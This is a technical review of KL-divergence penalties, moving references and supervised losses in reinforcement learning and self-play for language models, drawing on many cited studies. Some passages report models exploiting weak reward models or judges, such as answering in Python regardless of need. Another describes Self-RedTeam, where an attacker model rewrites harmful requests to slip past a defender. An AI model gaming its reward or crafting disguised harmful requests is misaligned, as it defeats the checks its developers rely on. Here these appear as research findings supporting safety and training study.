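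The gradient of K1, ln(π/π_ref), is ∇ ln π. Its average over the model's own responses is Σ π · ∇ ln π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Putting K1 in the reward omits this term and so still gives the correct expected gradient, while putting K1 in the loss keeps only this term and so adds noise but no penalty.

K3 in the loss does restrain the model, but Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that it follows the gradient of forward KL. They found this version in several popular open-source projects and regard it as a bug. K3 in the reward can be worse than no penalty. It penalizes the response that has become unlikely by 0.24 and the one that has become likely by only 0.06, so subtracting it from the reward makes the unlikely response even less likely.

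### What the estimators do in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both positions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with fresh responses, a fixed reference and values of β from 0.05 to 1. The table shows their results alongside the average pull on the difference between the two raw scores in the 73/27 example. A positive value means a pull back towards the reference, and the correct value is 0.197.

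| Estimator and position | Pull in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.197 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | −0.034 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.231 | Stable |

K2 in the loss would also give 0.197, but Shah and colleagues didn't test it.

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward produced the better models. At β = 0.05, it improved Qwen's scores over K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6.21% on maths and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gain was larger on maths (15.94%) than on the sciences (3.65%), so the finding that a correct gradient helps mainly outside the training subject holds for Qwen but not for Llama. Shah and colleagues couldn't explain the advantage of K1 in the reward by the models' entropy or forward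 KL.

Lower values of β gave higher scores in both stable versions. In another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best. So even a correctly coded penalty can be unnecessary, at least with fresh data and rewards that a program can check.

The choice between K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss probably matters more when the model is far from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, and it stayed close to its reference. The correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave about the same reward for the same KL. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while K3 in the loss reduced it little. Several rounds of self-play could also move a model far from its reference.

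Researchers disagree about how to apply the KL penalty to long responses. The full gradient penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it, because earlier tokens affect later ones. This is correct for the objective but noisy. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue for penalizing each token only for its own divergence and putting that penalty in the loss. Their evidence is a test of answering questions with a search engine, where standard GRPO scored 31.2% and WARP, a method with a whole-response penalty and a moving reference, scored 10.6%. WARP differs from GRPO in more than the penalty, so this is weaker evidence than Shah and colleagues' direct comparison, though the task is closer to a long game. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt a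 corrected K3. That seems the better default for short responses, such as SPC's critiques.

### Penalties on stored responses

All these estimators assume that the current model wrote the responses. Suppose the two responses were instead stored in round one, when the model gave each 50%, and the model now gives them 73% and 27%. The correct KL is still 0.11, but the plain average of K1 over the stored responses is −0.12, even though KL can't be negative, and the plain average of K3 is 0.15.

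Old data also biases the gradients. K1 in the loss has no effect on average with fresh data, but with old data it lowers the probability of every stored response, whether it won or lost. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that K1, K2 and K3 all give biased gradients on old data, with K2 usually the least biased.

Multiplying each estimate by the response's probability ratio corrects their average. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applies this correction to K3, token by token. Without it, K3's gradient weights each token by its reference probability divided by its current probability. This weight has no upper limit, and it reaches 1,000 if the reference model gives a token a 10% probability and the current model gives it 0.01%. According to DeepSeek-AI, such updates add noise that builds up and makes training unstable. They also found that models did better in some subjects, such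 as maths, with a weak penalty or none.

Token-level and whole-response corrections have the same drawbacks for the KL as for the reward. Zhang and Ba avoid part of the problem by calculating the KL over many possible next tokens instead of only the stored one. Calculating it exactly over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, but in their search test, using only the 32 most likely tokens gave an average score of 42.2%, compared with 42.3% when they also estimated the rest.

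Another solution follows from the formula for π*. At the best policy, the penalised reward R − β · ln(π/π_ref) is the same for every response. In the example, it is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 for the first and 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 for the second. If the code subtracts the penalty before averaging over a prompt's responses to get the baseline, every advantage at the best policy is zero, whichever checkpoint wrote the responses. Training then has the right stopping point without probability ratios. Tang and Munos make the equivalent point that a squared log ratio is the only penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged on stored data.

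This also limits how far training lowers the probability of losing responses. As a losing response becomes less likely, its penalised reward rises, and the lowering stops once that reward matches the others. But with a small β, this happens only at extremely low probabilities. The method also needs several responses to each prompt, such as SPC's four critiques per planted error. It can't correct rewards that a new opponent has made obsolete.

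Shah and colleagues tested the usual versions on moderately old data. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with generation running 5, 10 or 20 updates behind training and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty and with two of the versions, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized it. A penalty can therefore help with old data even when its gradient is biased. However, a round of SPAG takes about 390 updates, so merged games are much older than any data in this test.

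For monitoring, a developer can avoid the problem by having the current model write a few hundred new responses to stored prompts. This takes far less compute than playing new games because measuring KL doesn't require an opponent or a score.

### References that move slowly

A reference can also follow the model gradually instead of jumping at the end of each round. After every few updates, the code sets

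reference weights ← η · reference weights + (1 − η) · current weights

with η slightly below 1. This is an exponential moving average. Zhang and Ba got their best results with η = 0.99 and a refresh every ten updates. At that rate, the starting weights still make up half of the reference after about 690 updates, and 31% after three rounds of SPAG's length. The reference is therefore somewhere between a fixed one and a previous-round one. In the long run it follows the model anywhere, so it limits the speed of drift and not the total.

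In Zhang and Ba's search test, replacing GRPO's fixed reference with a moving one raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 31.2% to 34.8%. On six maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% with the moving reference and 50.3% with standard GRPO. They also needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

Too large a KL coefficient β can itself make training unstable. Zhang and Ba showed that, near the reference, training is stable only if the learning rate times β times λ_max is below 1 + η. λ_max measures how sharply the model's outputs respond to the most sensitive change in its weights. Above the limit, each correction overshoots the reference by more than the last. η is 1 for a fixed reference, which gives a limit of 2, and close to 1 for a slowly moving reference, so the limit is nearly the same.

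*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on maths problems without giving it the answers, and uses a slow-moving copy of the model to help decide which answers count as correct. For each problem, the current model writes 24 solutions and the copy writes eight, and the most common final answer among the 32 is treated as correct. The current model's solutions earn 1 if they match that answer and 0 otherwise. A filter can also remove solutions that the models wrote with unusually high confidence. The printed objective has no KL term, so the copy influences training only through its votes.

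Bai and colleagues compared this with SRT, an earlier method in which only the current model votes, using Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Checkpoint | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.50% | 0.83% | 9.61% |
| SRT, best | 79.20% | 12.50% | 19.69% |
| SRT, final | 47.50% | 7.50% | 16.12% |
| M-GRPO, final | 79.70% | 12.50% | 27.12% |
| M-GRPO with filter, final | 79.75% | 14.58% | – |

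The original table labels both the third and fourth rows SRT, but the fourth must be M-GRPO because it matches the LiveCode gain that Bai and colleagues report in the text. The text also gives a score of 40.09% on the science benchmark GPQA, but the table doesn't include that score.

M-GRPO kept SRT's gains and avoided its later collapse, which sampling more solutions in SRT only delayed. This is good evidence for using a slowly updated judge, but it doesn't show that a slowly updated KL reference would have the same effect. When a model votes on its own answers, a popular mistake can earn rewards and become more popular. Using an older copy of the model as the judge slows that process. Taboo's word matching can't drift in this way, and neither can SPC's solver as long as its weights stay fixed.

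## What experiments and theory show about KL penalties in repeated self-play

Shah and colleagues found that a small KL penalty can steady training on moderately old data, but their model solved number puzzles without an opponent. The most direct test in self-play is in *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which compares one self-play method with and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. By the third round, the penalty made a large difference.

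### The preference game in RSPO

In RSPO (Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization), two copies of a language model answer the same prompt and a smaller model judges which answer is better. Each copy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This setup can represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is impossible with a single score for each answer.

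Tang and colleagues built on an earlier method called SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization). In each round, the current model π_t writes five answers to every prompt. The judge's verdicts give an estimate of P(y ≻ π_t), the probability that answer y beats a typical answer from the same model. Training then minimises

L = E[(ln[π_θ(y)/π_t(y)] − η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½])²] + λ · D(π_θ, μ)

The squared term moves each answer's log probability up or down in proportion to how far its win rate is from one half, and η sets the step size. D is a divergence from the original model μ, weighted by λ. Setting λ = 0 gives SPPO.

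Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and the judge prefers the first to the second 90% of the time. The first answer is compared with a copy of itself half the time, so its win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and the second answer's is 0.3. With η = 1, training multiplies their probabilities by e^0.2 and e^−0.2. After rescaling, the first answer's probability is about 60%.

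SPPO has no penalty towards the original model, but its update approximates the best policy under a KL penalty towards the previous checkpoint, with β = 1/η. So the experiment roughly compares using only the previous checkpoint as a reference with using both the previous checkpoint and a fixed reference.

### What the penalty changed

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and about 60,000 prompts, split into three parts so that each round used new prompts. The judge, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an automatic judge, corrected for that judge's preference for long answers. The original model scored 17.11%.

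| Penalty towards the original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 26.70% | 28.78% | 29.97% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 25.52% | 32.26% | 34.21% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.16% | 27.91% | 35.44% | 0.714 |

More rounds didn't help the unpenalised model catch up. Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, and its best checkpoint, again from round three, reached 29.17%. Performance then declined, but less with a reverse KL penalty. They suspect the model over-optimised by learning to exploit the small judge's mistakes. That is plausible, but a run longer than three rounds also has to reuse prompts, so overfitting to them may have contributed.

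The combined penalty ranked last after the first round but first at the end. Anyone who chose a penalty based on the results of a single round, as Cheng and colleagues did for SPAG, would have rejected it.

Other models gained less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 38.77% with SPPO to 43.66% with RSPO, and Gemma-2-2B from 50.54% to 51.83%. Llama did about as well with SPPO and an 8-billion-parameter judge as with RSPO and the small judge, which fits the idea that the penalty partly makes up for a weak judge.

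Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of several answers to the same prompt overlaps, so lower scores mean more variety. Without a penalty, it hardly changed, going from 0.751 after round one to 0.758 after round three. With reverse KL, it fell from 0.747 to 0.691. The penalty therefore increased variety, though SPPO had not collapsed without it. Tang and colleagues argue that the original model already answers in many different ways, and that pulling the trained model towards it preserves this variety.

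The effects on length are harder to explain. Stronger reverse KL and chi-squared penalties made answers longer, but a simple pull towards the original model should have made them shorter, because its answers were the shortest. They averaged 1,676 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO and 2,286 for the combined penalty after round three. The penalty probably affects training in some way besides limiting how far the model moves from the original.

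Forward KL on its own made answers shorter but lowered the win rate. Tang and colleagues combined forward KL (weight 0.1) with reverse KL (weight 0.5) to control the length of Mistral's answers. For Llama and Gemma, reverse KL alone worked best.

These results don't carry over directly to merged rounds. Every round of RSPO trained on new answers from the current model, so no data was more than one round old. The judge was a learned model, whereas Taboo uses word matching. Tang and colleagues also tuned the type and weight of the penalty for each model but ran SPPO at its default settings, which favours RSPO. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain the seven-point gap for Mistral, but it could explain the 1.3-point gap for Gemma.

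### Language Self-Play doesn't vary the penalty

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for the penalty in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. In their game, one Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model plays both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which follows them. The solver is trained to raise a reward model's score for its answers and the challenger is trained to lower it, so the instructions should get harder as the solver improves. Kuba and colleagues call the KL penalty pivotal because it also stops the challenger from winning with meaningless strings.

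Their experiments don't test this, because no run removes the penalty or changes its weight. One experiment starts self-play from the base model, and the other starts it from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In the first, the model trained with the basic game won 40.1% of comparisons with the base model, compared with 40.6% when the game included an extra reward for quality and 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on human-chosen prompts. The base model would win a third of comparisons with itself and tie another third.

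There is good theoretical reason to expect a KL penalty to discourage gibberish. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a model departs from its reference at a constant fraction of positions, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose the reference gives each token of a nonsense string a probability of 0.1%, and the trained model gives each a probability close to 100%. Each token then adds about 6.9 nats, and 100 tokens add 690. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 69, far more than any likely reward.

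Fluent tricks incur a much smaller KL penalty. If the reference already answers 1% of questions in Python, a model that always answers in Python diverges from it by only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, over the whole response. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46.

Kuba and colleagues encountered this kind of trick. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python even when that clearly didn't help, and some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense. When they had the original model score the quality of each exchange and added that score to both players' rewards, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

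A simpler explanation for these failures may be that the penalty had no effect on average. The printed loss includes the K1 estimator directly, and the gradient of that term averages to zero, so it only adds noise. If the code does the same, these runs had no working KL penalty and are weak evidence about whether one would have helped.

### Why a fixed reference lets self-play settle

Without a fixed reference, self-play can cycle. With updates like SPPO's, as in fictitious play, only the players' *average* play is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. This guarantee is less useful for language models because developers usually deploy the last checkpoint rather than a mixture of all of them.

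A fixed reference changes the game. Each player now maximises its payoff minus a penalty for leaving the reference, and this penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Tang and colleagues show that the latest policy approaches it:

KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ [1/(1 + ητ)]^t · KL(π* ‖ μ)

Here π* is the penalised equilibrium and τ is the weight of the penalty in the game. If ητ = 0.1, the bound halves about every seven rounds. After three updates beyond the first, the bound is still three quarters of its starting value, so the theorem doesn't show that a three-round run gets close to π*. The theorem also assumes exact updates on fresh data. Forward KL alone doesn't meet its convexity condition, but a suitable mixture of forward and reverse KL can.

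The penalised equilibrium differs from that of the original game. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors have a reference policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. The last column shows how much an unpenalised opponent could win per game by always playing paper, the best reply.

| β | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's gain |
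|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the reference itself) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 35% | 31% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |

A stronger KL penalty makes self-play settle faster and more reliably, but on a worse policy that keeps more of the reference's weaknesses. Using the previous round's policy as the reference avoids this lasting bias but removes the fixed point, because the reference changes as the policy is trained. α-SPIN's small pull towards the base model would in principle restore a fixed point.

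Moving the reference to the latest checkpoint carries another risk if that checkpoint has become very predictable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested agents that learned with a reference policy fitted to expert behaviour. The researchers kept the reference's average action fixed, at 60% of the best possible performance, and gradually reduced the variance of its actions. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded and training became unstable. Those agents weren't language models, but a language model that lost variety in round three would probably make a poor reference for round four for the same reason.

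### Finding an equilibrium in stored games

The convergence result assumes that the players can keep generating games. With a stored dataset, they can't test whether a rare move's good results were luck. The standard protection is *pessimism*, lowering the estimated value of moves that are rare in the data. It requires a measure of uncertainty for every move, which is hard to build and tune for a language model.

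Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, proved that a KL penalty can make this extra step unnecessary in two-player zero-sum games where each player makes one move. Their procedure fits a model of the payoff to the stored games by least squares, then finds the equilibrium of the penalised game with those estimated payoffs. The second step can use self-play, but the players meet only inside the payoff model and generate no new games. With n stored games, the total amount the two players could still gain by switching to their best replies, after penalties, is at most

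constant × (1/β + 1/β³) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n

C measures how well the data covers the relevant moves, |G| is the number of candidate payoff models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With ten times as many games, this bound falls to a tenth of its value, while earlier bounds, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n, fall only to about a third.

However, the bound depends strongly on β. The factor 1/β + 1/β³ is 2 when β = 1 and 1,010 when β = 0.1, the weight SPC used. A developer using β = 0.1 would need about 500 times as many games to get the same bound as with β = 1, though the real loss may be much smaller than the bound.

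The data must also cover *unilateral deviations*, meaning every move one player could make while the other plays its equilibrium strategy. If each player has 100 possible moves and the equilibrium uses one of them for each, the data has to cover 199 of the 10,000 pairs. For SPC, the stored games would need to show how the best critic handles every kind of planted error, and how every kind of critique does against the best generator. Later rounds could help because they bring in stronger players, but there is no guarantee that a few rounds are enough.

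Pessimism becomes unnecessary partly because the penalty limits how far an estimate can move the policy. In this setting, the learned policy never gives a move more than e^(2/β) times its reference probability. The penalised objective is also curved around its optimum, so the harm from a small error is proportional to its square. Payoff errors shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the harm they cause shrinks roughly as 1/n. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, errors from cases where both players deviate from the equilibrium together cancel, so the data can leave most pairs of moves uncovered.

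Different assumptions about the data explain why this result seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who argued that ordinary KL protects too little against rare responses with lucky rewards. They wanted a guarantee when the data covers a good policy but leaves many other responses almost unseen. Zhang, Chen and Jiang assume that the data covers any move one player might try against an equilibrium opponent, which largely rules out that problem. At β = 0.1, the limit of e^(2/β) is far too loose to restrain a rare response. Huang and colleagues' case is therefore the greater concern for a developer with small β and patchy data.

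Two related papers extend the theory, with complications:

- **Games with several moves.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, give a 1/n guarantee for games of H steps. Their theorem requires 1/β + ln(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²), where α is the smallest positive probability the reference gives to any move. If the reference ever chooses between two moves, α is at most one half and ln(1/α) is at least 0.69, while the right-hand side is never above 0.25. As printed, then, the guarantee covers no game in which there is anything to learn. The proof that self-play converges inside the estimated game doesn't use this condition.
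- **Games that aren't zero-sum.** Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, require coverage of one player's deviations while the others follow the *reference* model. This is easier to check because the reference is known and the equilibrium isn't. They obtain a 1/n rate for Nash equilibria and 1/√n for coarse correlated equilibria, a broader type that simple self-play can find efficiently. With two players, the Nash bound includes a factor of e^(2/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.1. Their coverage constant is also at least as large as the number of possible responses. That is manageable for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" but hopeless for free text.

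The payoff model is the most useful idea in this work for merged rounds. The result of one particular move against another stays valid when the opponent changes, unlike a stored win rate. A model fitted to such pairs could therefore use data from every round to estimate how an old planted error would do against the current critic. But this brings back a learned judge that the players could exploit. The theorems also assume independent games, whereas in merged data the players of round three have learned from the results of rounds one and two.

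SPAG and SPC never fit a payoff model, so these guarantees don't apply to them. The theory makes it plausible that a fixed reference helps with stored games, but nobody has proved it for the updates these systems use.

### Does the penalty cause mode collapse?

The most serious criticism of KL penalties is that they leave a model's responses with too little variety. In *mode collapse*, a model puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response even though others are just as good. That would be especially harmful in self-play, because a critic learns to find only one type of error if the generator plants only that type.

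GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that mode collapse can happen even when training works perfectly. The best policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the KL coefficient. When β is 0.001, a common value, earning just 0.1 more reward than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 10^43, so in practice the policy produces only one kind of response.

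Equal rewards cause a different problem. Suppose two correct methods earn the same reward, and the reference uses one 60% of the time and the other 0.6% of the time. The best policy keeps this 100-to-1 ratio whatever the value of β, and the same is true with forward KL. Lowering the penalty therefore doesn't make the rare method more common relative to the other.

The best reply comes from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which argues that maximising average reward causes the collapse towards a single response, and that the KL term counteracts this but needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula is consistent with this, since raising β from 0.001 to 0.1 reduces the ratio in the first example from 10^43 to 2.7. Removing the penalty wouldn't restore the rare method in the second example either, because plain reward maximisation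 doesn't favour an even split.

A KL penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference model can produce, but that probability can be too small to matter in training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL-penalised generator can't collapse, based on these probabilities staying above zero. This conclusion is too strong, because no program will ever sample a response whose probability is 10^−43.

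GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL term and change the reward. Their method, MARA, picks a good response that the reference often gives and adds a bonus to good responses that the reference gives less often. The bonus is β times the difference in log reference probability. In the example with 60% and 0.6%, it is β · ln 100, or 0.46 with β = 0.1, and the best policy then uses both methods equally. They report that MARA improves quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. MARA needs a reliable threshold for what counts as good, which a program can supply for maths answers but not easily for Taboo clues.

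The argument changes in a game because the reward for a response depends on how the opponent adapts. If a generator keeps planting sign errors, a learning critic should get better at catching them, which makes other errors more rewarding. This shift happens only if the critic adapts, and old games in a merged set slow it by continuing to reward the generator for errors the critic now catches.

Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL matters. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (ICML 2026) argues that reverse KL reinforces the first successful solution found in training, and proposes an approximation to forward KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also question the usual reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They point out that training on checkable rewards often raises a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowers its chance of solving a problem within several attempts, and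 that models often lose earlier skills.

GX-Chen and colleagues consider the strength of the KL penalty and the sizes of the rewards more important than whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL. Their analysis concerns where training would end if it reached the optimum, but a model can lose variety before then by seeing one solution early, so both accounts could be right. In RSPO, reverse KL increased variety the most and forward KL didn't improve it, though clipping in the forward KL estimate may have weakened that penalty. Forward KL therefore isn't a reliable way to fix lost variety in self-play.

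### Recipes that leave the penalty out

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *SD-MAR* (2026), a method for reasoning about several images, drops it so that the model can explore new ways of reasoning, and uses clipping to prevent very large updates. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that GLM-5 and recent Kimi models also train without one. He shows a run of OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0) in which the reward climbed over about a million responses. The model's KL from its starting point rose and then fluctuated, with no sign of harm.

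In TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's group found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final recipe. They considered drift from the *behaviour policy* a bigger problem than drift from the original model. Instability grew when tasks took more than ten turns and was absent when they took fewer than five.

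Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. A program that checks a maths answer applies the same test however far the model has moved from its reference, but a learned judge becomes less reliable as answers become less like those it trained on. That explains much of the difference between these recipes and RSPO, where a 0.4-billion-parameter judge decided every comparison.

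Self-play fits neither case neatly. Taboo and SPC score their games without a learned judge, but a generator can still over-optimise against one critic's weaknesses, just as a chat model can exploit a reward model, and a program that checks the rules won't detect this. Verifiable scoring therefore weakens the argument for a KL penalty in self-play but doesn't eliminate it.

The recipes also use fresh or nearly fresh responses, which provide some protection against drift. Lambert describes research in which models trained on their own fresh responses tended to stay close to the original model and forgot less as a result. The amount they forgot closely tracked their KL divergence from the original model. Using the model's own current responses accounted for the whole advantage over supervised training. Merged games from earlier rounds offer less of this protection, so evidence that training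 on fresh data works without a KL penalty is only weak evidence that merged training does too.

Some of the best results come from methods that keep the KL penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a method with a correctly calculated penalty and a regularly updated reference that beats DAPO, a popular method without a KL penalty, by up to six percentage points on competition maths. The new method also changes how it weights old responses, so the improvement may not come from the penalty.

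A simple experiment is still missing for merged self-play. A group could train the same starting checkpoint on the same merged games with β = 0 and with a fixed-reference penalty at two or three weights, keeping the SFT loss the same in every run. After the first round, each model should generate its own games. The comparison should run for at least three rounds, because the penalty with the best final result in RSPO was behind SPPO after one round.

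## The supervised loss: which examples to add and how much weight to give them

Self-play systems usually compute the KL penalty only on game prompts. A deployed model must also answer ordinary questions, and two models with the same KL on Taboo prompts can answer those questions very differently. With an SFT loss, a developer can add prompts from outside the game and train the model towards known responses to them.

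### How the supervised loss differs from KL

Suppose a model has two weights. Its answers to game prompts depend on their sum, and its answers to chat prompts depend only on the second. If training raises the first weight by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the sum doesn't change, so the KL on game prompts stays at zero even though the chat answers have changed. Real models share many weights between tasks, so a penalty on game prompts probably gives other prompts some protection, but the KL on game prompts doesn't measure how much.

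The two terms can also pull in different directions on the same prompt. In the earlier example, training moved two responses from 50% each to 73% and 27%. The table shows how strongly each term pulls the difference between their raw scores back towards zero, which corresponds to a 50/50 split. A negative number means the term pushes the scores further apart.

| Term | Pull towards 50/50 |
|---|---|
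| KL penalty | 0.20 × β |
| SFT loss, every example gives the first response | −0.27 × α |
| SFT loss, every example gives the second response | 0.73 × α |
| SFT loss, examples sampled from the reference model | 0.23 × α |

The SFT loss works against the KL penalty if its examples all contain the response that training already favours, and works with it if they all contain the other response. At the start of training, the KL penalty has no gradient because the model still equals its reference, but the SFT loss moves the model towards its examples from the first update.

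The last row of the table is a special case. The average negative log-likelihood of responses sampled from the reference model is

−E_ref[ln π_θ(y | x)] = KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) + constant

An SFT loss on the starting model's own responses amounts to a forward KL penalty. It can cover any prompts the developer chooses and doesn't require keeping the reference model in memory during training.

### Self-RedTeam: a KL penalty with and without a supervised loss

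*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of an added SFT loss in adversarial self-play. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle safely, and the defender responds. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused. Half of the requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything loses many games.

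Self-RedTeam trains online for about 200 steps, with new games at each step. Every run subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, with a weight of 0.01, using the initial checkpoint as a fixed reference. Some runs add an SFT loss on 30,000 examples that the initial model generated from harmless prompts. In most runs, both players write private reasoning before they answer, so the examples need reasoning too. The model first answered each prompt normally, then wrote a line of thought that could have led to its answer. A filter removed the few examples with harmful content or mistaken refusals.

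The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the percentage of disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test set that got a harmful response. All the self-play runs used private reasoning. The last model is a version of Llama with its tendency to refuse removed.

| Model | Chat: start | Chat: self-play | Chat: self-play + SFT | Harmful: start | Harmful: self-play | Harmful: self-play + SFT |
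|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.1% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 86.6% | 51.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4% | 20.7% | 34.9% | 86.4% | 31.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.9% | 21.0% | 38.1% | 74.2% | 27.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 67.5% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 19.2% | 10.5% | 16.3% | 99.1% | 53.6% | 24.0% |

Chat quality fell sharply in every self-play run without the SFT loss, despite the KL penalty. Adding the loss brought all three Qwen models back to their starting level and reversed part of the decline in the Llama models. The KL weight in these runs was low (0.01), and Liu and colleagues report no run with a higher one, so a stronger penalty might also have prevented some of the decline.

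The SFT loss reduced the safety gain for the four ordinary models, most of all for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 17 of the 55 points it had gained. The model without refusals became safer with the SFT loss but also more cautious in general. Its compliance with harmless requests that look harmful dropped from 91.8% to 80.6%. Its results also varied a lot between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of about eight points on the harmful requests.

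Much of the lost chat quality seems to come from the private reasoning rather than from self-play itself. When the players answered without private reasoning and trained without an SFT loss, all four ordinary models finished within two points of their starting chat scores, and the 14B model improved slightly. The SFT examples contain reasoning in the required format, so they may help mainly by teaching the model to write good answers in that format. A developer whose game doesn't introduce a new format may need the SFT loss less. Without the reasoning, however, Llama's compliance with harmless requests fell to 52.8%, compared with 93.6% when it used both reasoning and the SFT loss.

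The choice of general test also matters, because a model can get worse at following instructions while its MMLU score barely changes. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested stayed within half a point of its starting MMLU score, with or without the SFT loss. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the 14B model fell from 80.4% to 69.1% after self-play and recovered only to 74.3% with the SFT loss.

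The SFT loss made training take about a third longer. Liu and colleagues used the same SFT weight for Llama and Qwen but don't say what it was. They added the SFT loss to a weak KL penalty and report no runs without the penalty, so their results don't show whether an SFT loss could replace it.

### Where the examples come from

Self-play systems take their supervised examples from several places:

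| Examples | What they preserve | What they may teach by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction data | The ability to answer ordinary requests | The style and errors of whoever wrote the responses |
| The role's own starting data | The format and basic skill of the role | The skill level of that data, even after the model has passed it |
| Winning games | Moves that beat at least one opponent | Lucky wins and tricks that no longer work |
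| The model's responses from before training | The starting model's behaviour on the chosen prompts | The starting model's existing mistakes |

General instruction data is convenient because it already exists, but a developer should check who wrote it. SPAG used Alpaca to preserve the model's general ability, yet training Baichuan on Alpaca alone lowered its MMLU score by six points. The style, errors or narrow range of the responses may have caused the drop.

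A role's starting data is a good choice for a critic that must keep giving its verdict in a fixed format. But SPC's starting critiques, for example, don't cover ordinary conversation, so they wouldn't protect the model's ability to hold one. They could also hold the critic back once it finds errors that the original critiques would have missed. A merged run repeats the same examples every round, which makes the model more likely to memorise them.

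Adding an SFT loss on winning games gives extra weight to data the model already trains on. This can offset the push against losing responses, but it does nothing for prompts outside the game and gives outdated wins more influence. Winning games help stabilise the update, but they aren't trusted examples in the usual sense.

Responses from the starting model don't introduce a foreign style, and they take little compute because the model needs to generate them only once. But if self-play makes the model better at a task the examples cover, the SFT loss pulls it back towards its old answers. Reasoning written after the answer, as in Self-RedTeam, may also teach the model to produce plausible explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

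For merged self-play, the starting model's responses to general prompts look like the safest default if the starting model is already good at ordinary tasks. No experiment has compared the four sources in the same game.

### Why a pairwise loss can make both responses less likely

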